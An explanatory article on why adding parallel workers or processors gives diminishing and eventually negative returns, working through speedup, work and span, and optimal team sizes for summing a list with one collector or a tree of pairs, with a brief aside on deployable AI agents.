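# Diminishing returns to parallel workers: when adding people or AI agents stops speeding up a task

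## What it means for more workers to speed up a task

A bigger team usually finishes a job sooner if its members can split the work. But the gain shrinks as the team grows, and past a certain size, adding another worker can delay the result. Computer scientists have worked out much of the theory because programs that run on many processors at once face the same limits as teams of people.

Adding up a long list by hand is about the simplest case. One person who adds one number a second without resting needs about eleven and a half days to add a million numbers. A manager could instead split the list among 100 people with 10,000 numbers each, 1,000 people with 1,000 each, or 10,000 people with 100 each. The team of 100 would finish adding in almost three hours, and the team of 10,000 in under two minutes. Somebody would then have to gather and add the subtotals, and there would be 100 of these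 from the smallest team and 10,000 from the largest. It is not obvious which team would have the grand total first, or whether some other team size would be faster than all three.

*A Sophomoric Introduction to Shared-Memory Parallelism and Concurrency* (Grossman, 2016), a set of notes for programming students, gives one example where extra workers speed up a task and one where they don't. Four processors can add up a long list in roughly a quarter of the time one would take, since combining their four subtotals takes only three more additions. But a cook with a single potato to slice does better alone than by cutting it into quarters, passing these to four helpers and collecting the slices. Dividing the work helps with the list because each processor does a lot of adding before it hands over a subtotal, whereas each helper does almost no slicing before handing back the pieces.

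### Speedup, efficiency, work and span

Write n for the number of items in the job, p for the number of workers and T(p) for the time the job takes with p workers. The *speedup* is the time one worker needs divided by the time p workers need:

S(p) = T(1) / T(p)

One worker adding eight numbers needs seven additions, because the first combines two numbers and each later one includes one more, so T(1) = 7. Two workers can each add four of the numbers at the same time, which takes three steps. One of them then adds the two subtotals. If passing a subtotal takes no time, the total is four steps, for a speedup of 7/4 = 1.75.

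*Efficiency* is the speedup divided by the number of workers, here 1.75/2 = 0.875. An efficiency of 1 would mean that no worker's time was wasted. Here, two workers for four steps make eight worker-steps, and one eighth of that time was wasted because one worker had nothing to do during the last step.

*Work* is the total number of steps in a job, however many people share them. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so the work is 7. *Span* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Suppose four workers each add one pair of the numbers, then two of them each add a pair of the resulting subtotals, and then one adds the last two. The span is 3, and extra workers can't shorten it because the final addition can't start until both of its inputs exist. Four workers finish in three steps instead of seven, which gives a speedup of 7/3, or about 2.33, and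 an efficiency of 0.58.

The span depends on the method as well as on the job. A clerk who adds eight numbers by keeping a running total needs the previous total before each addition, so that method has a span of seven and helpers can't speed it up. The span also depends on what counts as a step, which is partly a convention. Grossman's diagram of an eight-number sum includes the steps in which the program splits the list in half, so its longest chain is longer than three.

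The definitions set two lower limits on T(p). It is at least the work divided by p, because p workers can do at most p steps at a time, and it is at least the span. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* calls these limits the "work law" and the "span law". Together they cap the speedup at p or at the work divided by the span, whichever is smaller. The chapter's example is a small program with a work of 17 and a span of 8, which can run at most 17/8, or 2.125, times as fast as on one processor, however many processors are added.

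A real schedule can come quite close to these limits if handing out the steps takes no time. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) presents the standard theorem that a job takes at most work/p + span, as long as no worker is idle while a step is ready to start. This is never more than twice the best possible time. For eight numbers and two workers, the two laws give a minimum of 3.5 steps and the theorem gives a maximum of 6.5. The actual time is 4 steps.

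Grossman warns that the numerator, T(1), is the time one worker takes using the team's method, which may be less efficient than the method a lone worker would choose. To judge whether a team was worth having, one should compare it with one worker using the best method for working alone, which usually makes the team's advantage look smaller.

### Gaining less, gaining nothing, losing time

People say "diminishing returns" when each extra worker adds less than the last, when an extra worker adds nothing, and when an extra worker makes the job slower. These situations have different remedies, and a single example can contain all three. In *Isoefficiency*, Grama, Gupta and Kumar (1993) calculated how efficiently a network of processors adds up lists of numbers. In their model, each processor adds its share of the list, and then the processors combine their subtotals in rounds. Each round takes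 two steps, and doubling the number of processors adds one round. The times below are derived from their efficiencies for 64 numbers. Their figures stop at 32 processors, and the row for 64, with one number on each processor, extends the same formula.

| Processors, p | Time T(p), in steps | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 14 | 4.6 | 0.57 |
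| 16 | 12 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 12 | 5.3 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 13 | 4.9 | 0.08 |

Going from four processors to eight saves six steps, or one and a half per added processor. The next eight save only two steps in total, the sixteen after that save none, and the last thirty-two add one. A graph of time against the number of workers would fall steeply, level out, and then begin to climb.

A time curve that levels out is not evidence of wasted effort, because the curve levels out even when the work divides perfectly. If 64 steps could be split evenly among processors, with no combining, doubling from one processor to two would save 32 steps and doubling from 32 to 64 would save only one, yet the efficiency would be 1 throughout. Waste is visible in the efficiency, or in a plot of the speedup, which is a straight line for a perfectly divided job.

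A flat stretch can have more than one cause. The one in the table, between 16 and 32 processors, is something of a coincidence, because the extra round of combining takes exactly as long as the two steps saved on adding. More often, the job has reached its span. Westrick's graph of speedup against processors rises in an almost straight line at first, then flattens towards work divided by span. Gains can also resume after a flat stretch. With eight numbers, a third worker saves no time, since the job still takes four steps, but a fourth worker cuts it to three.

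The line can climb only if other people have to spend time on the extra worker. If coordination took no time, a sensible manager could never lose time by adding a worker, because that worker could just stand by. The ideal computer in *Parallel Algorithms* has this property because the model leaves out the time that scheduling takes. Suppose instead that receiving a colleague's subtotal and adding it in takes as long as ten ordinary additions. Then two workers need 3 + 10 = 13 steps to add the eight numbers, while one person working alone needs 7. According to IBM's *Multiprocessor response time*, a program that isn't written to run in parts gains nothing from a machine with several processors. It may even run slower there, because of delays as it moves between processors and extra overhead from locks, which stop two processors from changing the same data at once. If the line has a lowest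 point, the number of workers there is the optimal number, p*.

A larger team can finish a task sooner but be worse value for money, because it can use more working time in total. In a teaching example from Rocha and Marques's *Performance Analysis* (2018), a program takes 1,000 units of time on one processor and 100 on sixteen. It runs ten times faster but uses 1,600 units of processor time instead of 1,000. In *Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems* (1989), Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska proved that this tradeoff has a limit, since a team's efficiency and the fraction of its maximum speedup that it has reached always add up to more than one. A team with an efficiency of only 0.3 has therefore reached more than 70 percent of its maximum speedup.

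The useful yardstick is again work divided by span. According to *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, Kim's (2011) summary of that proof, doubling a team one ninth the size of this ratio raises the speedup by at least 80 percent, while doubling a team four times the size of the ratio raises it by at most 25 percent. Eager and colleagues call the team size with the highest ratio of efficiency to time the "knee". For the eight numbers, the knee is at two workers, although four would finish sooner. These results treat overhead as a fixed part of the job, as Kim notes, so they do not cover coordination work that grows with the team.

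A team that is far too big for one job may be about right for a larger one. Grama and colleagues found the same efficiency of 0.80 with 64 numbers on four processors, 192 numbers on eight and 512 numbers on sixteen.

### One job sooner, or more jobs a day

Everything so far concerns the time to finish one job. Many employers care more about how many jobs they finish in a day, and on that measure extra workers look much better. Suppose ten people have ten separate lists of a million numbers to add up. If each person takes one list, every list still takes eleven and a half days, as it would with a single worker, so the speedup on any one of them is 1. But the group finishes ten totals in the time one person would need for one. If the ten worked together on each list in turn, they would have the first total after little more than a day, but the last one slightly later than under the other plan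 because of the time spent handing over work.

Latency is the time it takes to finish a task, and throughput is the number of tasks finished in a given time. Martin's lecture slides on computer architecture, *Performance*, compare a car that carries five people at 60 miles an hour with a bus that carries sixty at 20 miles an hour. Over ten miles, the car has lower latency because it takes 10 minutes and the bus takes 30. The bus has higher throughput because, counting return trips, it moves 60 people an hour and the car moves 15. Which is better depends on the purpose. In Martin's examples, a scientific program needs low latency and a web server needs high throughput. IBM's *Multiprocessing* gives the examples of answering calls to a toll-free number, where adding people may well help, and driving a car, where adding people is a doubtful idea.

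Several workers can also attempt the same job without dividing it. If four people each add up all eight numbers, they do 28 additions between them and the answer still takes seven steps. If they are equally quick and never make mistakes, three of them contribute nothing. Repeating the job helps only when the attempts differ. On a hard mathematical problem, one of the four may find a solution that the others miss, and where people do make mistakes, they can check their answers against one another. Work and span do not measure the benefit of these differences.

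This matters to forecasters of AI progress because companies can copy AI models. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. They also point out that the number of AI chips can double every year, unlike the human population. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. A month earlier, Li and Lynette Bye, also of Epoch AI, had concluded that the computing hardware under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. Ten times as many agents could finish about ten times as many separate jobs.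 But forecasts of automated research depend on how much sooner they could finish one long project whose parts depend on each other, which is harder to estimate.

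## Summing numbers with one person collecting the subtotals

Suppose p workers share a list of n numbers equally. Each has n/p numbers and needs n/p − 1 additions to reach a subtotal. When all of them have finished, one person adds up the p subtotals, which takes another p − 1 additions. If passing on a subtotal takes no time, the number of steps is

T(p) = n/p + p − 2

The example program in *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms* adds up a list in the same way.

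A larger team adds up the list faster but gives the collector more subtotals to add. At one addition a second, the team of 1,000 finishes summing the million numbers first, after about 33 minutes. The teams of 100 and 10,000 both take two hours and 48 minutes. The team of 100 spends nearly all of that time on the list itself, while in the team of 10,000 nearly everyone spends most of it waiting for the collector.

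| Workers, p | Numbers per worker | Time T(p), in steps | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,098 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 2,498 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 2,498 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,098 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The ties occur because the formula gives the same result when you swap p and n/p. In the last row, each worker holds a single number and has nothing to add, so the collector does all the addition.

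### Why the best number is the square root

The rate at which the time changes as the team grows is

dT/dp = −n/p² + 1

The first term is the time one more worker saves on the list, and the second is the extra step the collector needs for one more subtotal. They cancel when p² = n, so the optimal number of workers is p* = √n. The second derivative, 2n/p³, is positive, so this is a minimum. The shortest time is 2√n − 2 steps, a speedup of (√n + 1)/2. For a million numbers, that means 1,998 steps and a speedup of 500.5.

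*Parallel Prefix Algorithms for the Registration of Arbitrarily Long Electron Micrograph Series* (2017), a study of software for aligning microscope images, reaches a similar result without calculus. The quantities n/p and p always multiply to n, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The software has to produce every running total, not just the last one, so each worker goes through its share twice. This replaces n with 2n, so the best number of workers becomes √(2n).

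The curve is quite flat around its lowest point. A team of 500 or of 2,000 needs 2,498 steps, 25 percent more than the best team. In general, a team k times the optimal size takes about (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum time. Any team from about 650 to 1,550 workers comes within 10 percent of the minimum. A manager who can guess the right size to within a factor of two therefore does fairly well, but a tenfold error makes the job take about five times as long as the minimum.

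Shopkeepers face the same arithmetic when they decide how much stock to order at a time. Large orders raise storage costs and small ones raise ordering costs, and the formula for the cheapest order size again involves a square root. Dobson (1988), in *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates*, calls it well known that the cost in this model is somewhat insensitive to the quantity ordered.

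### When each handover takes time

In practice the collector also has to receive each subtotal, read it and perhaps check it. Let c be the handover cost, the time it takes to receive and use one worker's result, measured in single additions. Leaving out a few steps that hardly matter for a long list,

T(p) ≈ n/p + cp

The same calculation now gives p* = √(n/c), a shortest time of 2√(nc) and a speedup of p*/2. If c, the number of steps per handover, rises from 1 to 100, the best team for a million numbers falls from 1,000 workers to 100. The job then takes about 20,000 steps instead of 2,000, and the speedup falls from 500 to 50. Because of the square root, mistakes about c have a fairly small effect. A manager who thinks c is four times its true value will hire half the best number of workers, and the job will take about 25 percent longer.

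The speedup at the optimum is p*/2, so the efficiency there is one half, whatever n and c are. A team that is one percent larger spends about one percent less time on the list and one percent more on collecting. At the optimum these changes cancel, so the two stages must be equally long. Everyone works during the first stage and only the collector works during the second, so about half of the team's time is spent idle. Gupta and Kumar (1993), in *Analyzing performance of large scale parallel systems*, showed more generally that a program on its optimal number of processors runs at one particular efficiency, which depends on the program, the machine and what one is trying to optimise. That efficiency is one half when there is a single collector and the aim is the shortest time.

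The balance between the stages also explains why a list four times as long supports only twice as many workers. Doubling the team doubles the collecting time, so each worker's share must also double to keep the two stages equally long. Twice as many workers can then sum a list four times as long, but the whole job takes twice as long. With c = 1, summing four million numbers is fastest with 2,000 workers and takes 3,998 steps.

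### Measurements on real computers

Lecture notes from Hunter College point out that in most parallel programs the cost of communication rises with the number of processes. It is less obvious that the cost rises in proportion to that number, as it does with a single collector. Dutton, Mao and colleagues, in *Parallel Job Scheduling with Overhead*, tested almost the same formula. In their version one processor is in charge and each of the others adds c to the running time:

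T(p) = n/p + c(p − 1)

A job of 100 steps with c = 1 is then fastest on ten processors, where it takes 19 steps. Two processors are faster than one only if c is less than half the number of steps in the job.

Dutton and colleagues ran five standard test programs on up to 512 processors and fitted two curves to the running times, one that included handover time and one that didn't. The curve with handover time fitted better, but this is weak evidence by itself because a curve with an extra adjustable number can always fit at least as well. A program that sorted whole numbers gives stronger evidence, since it began to slow down beyond about 250 processors, which perfect division of the work can't explain. If the formula is right, the slowdown began even though each processor added only about 1/62,500 of the time the job would take on one processor. The other four programs were still speeding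 up at 512 processors, though more slowly than perfect division would predict, and it remains open whether they would also slow down with more processors. Dutton and colleagues left out two other test programs because they had little overhead to measure, so the results don't show that most programs behave like the sorting program.

The image-alignment study offers a more direct test of combining results one at a time. One software library in the study passed each running total from one process to the next in a single chain. The study increased the number of images and processes together, keeping eight images per process. With this library, the running time rose from 196 seconds on 16 processes to 2,041 seconds on 512. The versions that combined results in fewer rounds took, on average, about 43 percent longer at the larger size. The formula for the chain, 2n/p + p − 3, implies an 18-fold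 increase in steps, but the measured time grew about tenfold. The formula correctly predicts that the chain would slow down more than the other methods but overestimates how much, perhaps partly because some pairs of images take much longer to align than others.

A collector can also be a bottleneck in scientific software. *The Multithreaded version of FORM* describes a program for very long algebraic calculations, in which a master process works with worker processes. On one of the test computers, the master's own computing time became the limiting factor as the number of processors grew.

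### The fastest team and the team worth paying for

The last few hundred workers on the fastest team contribute very little. Going from 657 workers to 1,000 saves 179 steps out of 2,177, and an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably refuse. Suppose that each step of delay costs the employer v, and that each worker earns w per step, including time spent waiting. The total cost of the job is

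(v + wp) T(p)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

−vn/p² + vc + 2wcp = 0

Without the last term, this would be the condition for the fastest team. The last term accounts for wages, and it always makes the best team smaller. With a million numbers, c = 1 and v = 1,000w, the condition becomes 2p³ + 1,000p² = 1,000,000,000, and the best team has about 657 workers. They take 9 percent longer than the team of 1,000, but their wage bill is 28 percent lower. The 179 steps that the larger team saves are worth 179,000w to the employer but cost about 568,000w in extra wages.

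The best team size depends on how urgent the job is. If delay costs nothing, one worker is cheapest. If a step of delay costs 100 times a worker's wage, the best team has about 352 workers, and if it costs 10,000 times the wage, about 919.

One way to choose a team size without putting a price on delay is to use the "knee", which Eager and colleagues defined as the point where the ratio of efficiency to time is highest. In the formula with one collector, the knee is at √(n/3c), or about 577 workers for the million numbers. At that size, efficiency is 0.75 and the job takes roughly 15 percent longer than the minimum time. This is also the cheapest team for an employer who loses as much from each step of delay as these workers together earn in that step.

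All of these figures assume that the employer pays people while they wait for the collector. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated a firm's managers as processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many managers it has and how long it takes to act on information. According to *Efficient Parallel Addition*, which answers two questions Radner left open, that work used networks for adding numbers to study how firms should organise their management. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argued for counting the time managers are busy instead of the number of managers. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions however many people share them. If workers are paid only while adding, and can do other useful work while they wait, the wage bill is the same for every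 team, so the fastest team, which has 1,000 people, costs no more than any other.

### Handing out the numbers

So far, every worker has started with a share of the list. Suppose instead that there is only one copy, and one person has to read every number aloud to the workers. If reading a number takes as long as adding it, the reading alone takes a million steps, and one person could add up the whole list in that time. The speedup is therefore at most 1, however many workers there are.

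Faster reading helps, but reading time still limits the speedup. If reading a number takes a tenth as long as adding it, the speedup can't exceed 10. *Closed Form Solutions for Bus and Tree Networks of Processors Load Sharing* (Bataineh, Hsiung and Robertazzi, 1994) shows how quickly the speedup approaches such a limit as processors are added. In its model, a controller sends each processor its share of the data in turn, and a processor starts work once it has received its whole share. Processors that receive their shares earlier get larger ones, so that all of them finish together. For data that takes a tenth as long to send as to process, the paper's formula gives a speedup of 6.1 with ten processors, 8.5 with twenty and 9.9 with fifty. As more processors are added, the finishing time falls towards the time needed to send all the data.

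Bataineh and colleagues also considered a sender that does part of the processing. If it can't process while it sends, sharing the job saves time only if processing all the data takes longer than sending it. A sender that can do both at once saves time by sharing even when the two take equally long, because it can process half of the data while sending the other half. In that case the speedup approaches 2.

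Handing out inputs limits a team differently from collecting results. Bataineh and colleagues left out the collecting, and without it an extra worker never slows the job down, so the time curve levels off instead of rising again. With one collector, a list a hundred times as long allows ten times the speedup, but a reader who takes a tenth of a step per number limits the speedup to 10 however long the list is.

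### Where the square root comes from

The formula n/p + p − 2 assumes that the workers are equally fast, have equal shares and make no mistakes. It also assumes that one collector takes the subtotals one at a time, starting only when everyone has finished. Most of these assumptions can change and the best number of workers will still grow with the square root of n. For example, if some workers are slower, the first stage takes longer because the collector has to wait for the slowest.

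Unequal shares are faster if the collector can start before all the workers finish. With c = 1, a manager could give each worker one more number than the last, so that each subtotal arrives just as the collector is ready for it. The best team for a million numbers then has about 1,414 workers and finishes in about 1,415 steps, 29 percent sooner than the best team with equal shares. The best number of workers still grows with the square root of n, but it is √(2n) instead of √n.

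Allowing for mistakes may not change the best team size. If every addition has the same small chance of going wrong, the chance of a correct total doesn't depend on team size, because every team does the same number of additions. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) studies a case where team size does affect quality. Managers look for the best of n alternatives by comparing two at a time, and each comparison has some chance of eliminating the better one. The arrangement is otherwise much like summing, since the best alternative doesn't depend on how the items are grouped. One top manager compares the winners that the others send up and does no first-stage work, so the fastest organisation has √n + 1 people. As long as managers are right more often than wrong, that size also gives the highest chance of picking the best alternative and the lowest chance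 of picking the worst.

The square root arises because one person collects every subtotal, so collecting time grows in direct proportion to the team. The best team size p makes n/p equal to cp. Adding a few more collectors only lowers c. With four collectors, the best team for the million numbers would be about 2,000 workers and the job would take about 1,000 steps, but a list four times as long would still support only twice as many workers. For the best team to grow faster than the square root of the list's length, the number of collectors has to grow with the team, as it does when workers combine their subtotals in pairs.

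## Summing numbers in a tree of pairs

With 10,000 workers and a single collector, adding the million numbers takes 10,098 steps, nearly all of them done by the collector. The manager could instead split the workers into 100 groups of 100. Each worker adds up 100 numbers, one member of each group adds up that group's 100 subtotals, and one person adds up the 100 group totals. Each stage takes 99 steps, so the grand total is ready after 297 steps.

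With p workers in groups of g, the group collectors need about g steps and the last collector about p/g. These two quantities multiply to p, so their sum is smallest when both equal √p, which gives

T(p) ≈ n/p + 2√p

The slope, −n/p² + 1/√p, is zero when p = n^(2/3). For a million numbers, that means 10,000 workers and about 300 steps. The best team with a middle layer is therefore ten times as large as the best team with one collector, and it finishes almost seven times as fast.

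More layers shorten the job further. In the table below, people at every stage add up groups of the same size. Groups of 1,000 correspond to the single collector and groups of 100 to one middle layer.

| Size of each group | Rounds of adding | Workers | Steps for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| 100 | 3 | 10,000 | 297 |
| 10 | 6 | 100,000 | 54 |
| 2 | 20 | 500,000 | 20 |

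Smaller groups need more rounds, but each round is so much shorter that the total keeps falling until the groups are pairs.

### Adding in pairs

In the first section, four workers added eight numbers in three steps by adding them in pairs. If the numbers are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, the first step gives 4, 5, 14 and 8, the second gives 9 and 22, and the third gives the total, 31. A diagram of who passes results to whom looks like a tree, with the eight numbers as leaves and the total at the root.

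Each round halves the number of subtotals, so summing n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, where log₂ n is the number of times you halve n to reach 1. If n isn't a power of two, the number of rounds is the next whole number up. A million numbers take 20 rounds, and two million take only one more.

The number of additions is the same as before, but half of the workers finish after the first step, and half of the rest after the second. Summing a million numbers with 500,000 workers takes 20 steps, or ten million worker-steps, and the workers spend only a tenth of these adding. Grama, Gupta and colleagues, in *Analytical Modeling of Parallel Systems*, describe a tree with one processor per number as not "cost-optimal", because its total processor time grows faster than the time one processor would need.

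The waste is smaller if new lists keep arriving, since workers who finish early can start on the next one. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* states that, in economic models, a firm with a single batch of data hires more administrators only to process it faster. A firm that receives data regularly may also hire them to handle a faster flow of tasks. Radner analysed both cases.

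### Fewer workers, almost as fast

A much smaller team can use the same tree and lose little time. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that

T(p) ≤ span + (work − span)/p

The limit of work/p + span in the first section is a slightly looser form of this bound. The proof adds up the steps in each round. A round of s additions takes p workers s/p steps, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding adds at most (p − 1)/p of a step. Over all the rounds, the s/p terms add up to work/p, and the rounding adds at most span × (p − 1)/p.

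If n = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, the halvings come out even. The work is 1,048,575 additions and the span is 20, and dividing the work by the span suggests a team of about 52,000. Brent's bound guarantees that 52,429 workers can finish within 40 steps. In fact they need only 35, because each can add up 20 numbers in 19 steps, and 16 rounds of pairing then combine the subtotals. That is about 30,000 times as fast as one person. Ten times as many workers would need 20 steps, so adding about 472,000 people less than doubles the speed.

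### Paying for handovers

Brent ignored the time processors spend communicating. Let c again be the handover cost, which includes the addition itself. In each round, every worker who is still needed receives one result, and they all do so at the same time. The formula becomes

T(p) ≈ n/p + c log₂ p

Its slope is −n/p² + c/(p ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69, so the fastest team has p* = n ln 2/c workers. Suppose receiving a subtotal takes as long as 99 additions and adding it takes one more, so c = 100. With 2²⁰ numbers, the fastest team then has about 7,300 workers and takes about 1,430 steps. The workers spend roughly 140 of those steps on their own shares and the rest on handovers.

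Grama and colleagues use c = 2 and put the optimum at n/2 processors, where the formula above gives 0.35n. Their figure is higher because they differentiate the base-2 logarithm as if it were a natural one, but the running times at the two processor counts differ by less than a fifth of a step. For 64 numbers, 0.35n is about 22 processors, which is between the 16 and 32 that tied for the shortest time in the first section's table.

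The optimal share for each worker is c/ln 2, or about 1.44c numbers, however long the list is. Making the list four times as long therefore quadruples the optimal number of workers, whereas with a single collector that number only doubles. The table compares the two arrangements with c = 100.

| Numbers in the list | Best team, one collector | Steps | Best team, tree | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
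| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 102 | 20,480 | 7,268 | 1,427 |
| 2²² (about 4 million) | 205 | 40,960 | 29,073 | 1,627 |
| 2³⁰ (about 1 billion) | 3,277 | 655,360 | 7.4 million | 2,427 |

The fastest tree is poor value if the employer pays people to wait. Its efficiency is about 0.10 for the million numbers and falls as the list grows, while the fastest team with one collector always has an efficiency of 0.5. A tree of 1,024 workers also has an efficiency of about 0.5. It uses about ten times as many people as the fastest team with one collector and finishes about ten times as fast, in 2,024 steps.

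Overstaffing a tree adds little time. With ten times the best number of workers, the job takes 14 percent longer than the minimum, because the extra workers add only a few rounds. With a tenth of the best number, it takes 68 percent longer. When there is one collector instead of a tree, either mistake makes the job take about five times as long as its minimum.

### How fast any method could be

Each addition combines two values, so a subtotal can include at most two of the original numbers after one step, four after two steps, and 2ᵗ after t steps. The total must include all n numbers, so any method built from two-number additions needs at least log₂ n steps.

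Cook, Dwork and Reischuk studied a more flexible machine, in which processors share a memory. Any number of them may read a location at once, but only one may write to it at a time. They proved that the time such a machine needs to tell whether at least one of n bits is a 1 must grow at least in proportion to log n. Luo and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Lower Bounds on the Time to Compute a Simple Boolean Function*, give the bound as a constant times the logarithm of n to base 4.8. Adding up the bits can't be much easier, because a total above zero answers the same question.

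The base is greater than 2 because a processor can convey information by not writing. Suppose a memory location already shows whether its own block of bits contains a 1. A processor that has examined the neighbouring block writes a 1 to that location if it found one, and otherwise writes nothing. The location then covers both blocks, without any processor having to read its old contents. In the method that Luo and Tsitsiklis describe, a location can cover 13 bits after three steps, compared with eight for pairing. This cuts the time by a little over a quarter, but the time still grows with log n. The trick doesn't work for ordinary sums, because the new total depends on the old one.

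These limits depend on what the machine can do in one step. Slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Design and Analysis of Parallel Algorithms* describe a machine whose memory adds together all the values that processors write to one location at the same time. With a processor for each number, it can sum a list of any length in constant time, but only because the model doesn't count the time the memory spends adding.

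Handovers can also take less of the workers' time than the tree formula assumes. If a subtotal spends most of the handover in transit, its receiver can keep adding until it arrives. In 1993 Richard Karp and co-authors found the fastest way to sum numbers in the LogP model, which describes a machine by the delay of a message, the processor time spent sending and receiving it, the minimum gap between messages and the number of processors. The best tree is lopsided, with workers adding their own numbers first and their colleagues finishing at staggered times so that subtotals arrive one after another.

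A simplified version shows how much this can save. Suppose that a message takes 99 steps to arrive but takes up nobody's working time. Let N(t) be the length of the longest list that a team of any size can sum in t steps. The last addition combines the total that the final worker had one step earlier with a subtotal that a colleague sent 99 steps before that, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 100)

Before any message can arrive, a worker can only add numbers alone, so N(t) = t + 1 for t up to 99. By this rule, about 43,000 workers can sum 2²⁰ numbers in 355 steps. If each receiver must instead spend those 99 steps handling the message, the best tree takes about 1,430 steps. An employer who measures how long handovers take but not whether people can work during them could therefore misjudge the finishing time by a factor of four.

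### Distance

In all of these models, the time to pass on a result doesn't depend on how far it travels. But processors take up room, so results have to travel farther in a larger machine. Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, pointed out that N processors of unit volume can't fit into a ball with a radius smaller than about 0.62 times the cube root of N. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time to combine results from all of them must eventually grow at least as fast as that cube root. Having eight times as many processors doubles the radius of the ball but adds only three rounds to a tree, so in a large enough machine, distance affects the total time more than the number of rounds does.

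Using fewer processors and giving each more to do relaxes this limit but doesn't remove it. In t steps, signals can reach the final processor only from within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of processors that fit in that region is at most proportional to t³. Each can do at most t computations, so their total is at most proportional to t⁴. A job with n computations therefore takes time at least proportional to n^(1/4). *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think* (Fisher, 1988) proved a limit of this kind, and a stricter one, proportional to n^(1/3), for a job with n separate inputs.

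*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips at Meta, where distance already affects communication. The delay between chips in different racks in the same zone is 7 times as long as between chips in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. These longer delays come mainly from extra switches and longer cables. The time needed to pass on a result therefore depends on which chips are communicating. A sensible tree would combine results within each rack first and send them between buildings only in the last few rounds.

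On a single chip, distance can cancel the tree's advantage. In *Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce*, Luczynski, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared ways of summing on a chip with about 750,000 processors. Their formulas predicted the measured times to within 4 percent. For a row of 512 processors with one number each, the formulas give 516 clock cycles with a single collector and about 560 with a tree of pairs. The farthest number must cross 511 links either way, and the collector can add the numbers as fast as they arrive.

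If each processor instead holds a list of 256 numbers and the chip has to produce 256 totals, one for each position in the lists, a single collector takes about 131,000 cycles, the tree about 2,350, and a two-stage chain method about 1,200. In the first stage, a list of running totals travels along a chain within each group of about √p neighbours, and every processor adds its own numbers as the list passes. The group totals then travel along a second chain in the same way. The tree is slower because the processor at its root has to receive a list of 256 numbers in each of nine rounds, while no processor in the chains receives more than two lists.

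Computers that train AI models add up lists like these across many chips, and every chip needs a copy of the totals. A tree takes about 2 log₂ p steps, because the totals must also travel back down. *The Life of a Token* (2026) recommends trees for short lists, where delay matters most, and rings for long ones. In a ring, each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours. NVIDIA's standard communication software has both methods, according to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025). The software's tree method uses a chain inside each machine and a tree only between machines.

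The layout of the wires can matter more than the length of the list. *SHORTCUT* (2025) simulated 16 chips wired in a ring and found that passing data between neighbours was faster than a method with far fewer rounds, for every message size from a kilobyte to a gigabyte. But the simulation assumed that starting a message takes almost no time, and much of the benefit of fewer rounds comes from avoiding that delay.

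### Why grouping doesn't matter

A tree gives the right total because addition is associative, which means (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). A running total and a tree can keep the numbers in the same order and differ only in where the brackets go.

Computers break this rule slightly because they round. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A tree is usually more accurate than a running total, since each of a million numbers goes through about 20 roundings instead of up to a million, but the two totals often differ in the last digits.

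Small rounding differences can grow when a program repeats a calculation many times. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that these differences make programs harder to test, and that some deep learning systems are extremely sensitive to them. They also complicate audits of AI training runs, such as the one described in *OPEN-1B* (2026), which outsiders can check step by step on their own computers. Different hardware adds numbers in different orders, so without special care an honest run and an honest check could give different results. *CertiSum* (2026) describes how to prevent this, either by fixing one order of addition for every arrangement of processors or by keeping enough digits that rounding happens only once, at the end.

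### Which other jobs can use a tree

Election officials can add up votes by polling station, then by district, then by region, and the grouping doesn't affect the total. Finding the largest item in a list works the same way. But averaging the groups' averages can give the wrong answer. If one clerk has a single number, 2, and another has three numbers that average 4, the overall average is 3.5, not 3. Clerks who pass on a total and a count can merge these in any grouping and divide at the end. Medians are harder because the medians of two groups don't determine the median of the whole, so a clerk may have to pass on much of the list.

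A tree also works for some jobs that seem to require a fixed sequence, such as adding two very long numbers by hand, where each column needs the carry from the column to its right. *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms* gives a time proportional to n/p + log p for this job, the same as for summing a list. One way to achieve this is to give each worker a block of columns and have them work out what the block passes on with and without an incoming carry. The answers for two neighbouring blocks can then be combined into answers for the joint block, and the grouping again doesn't affect the result.

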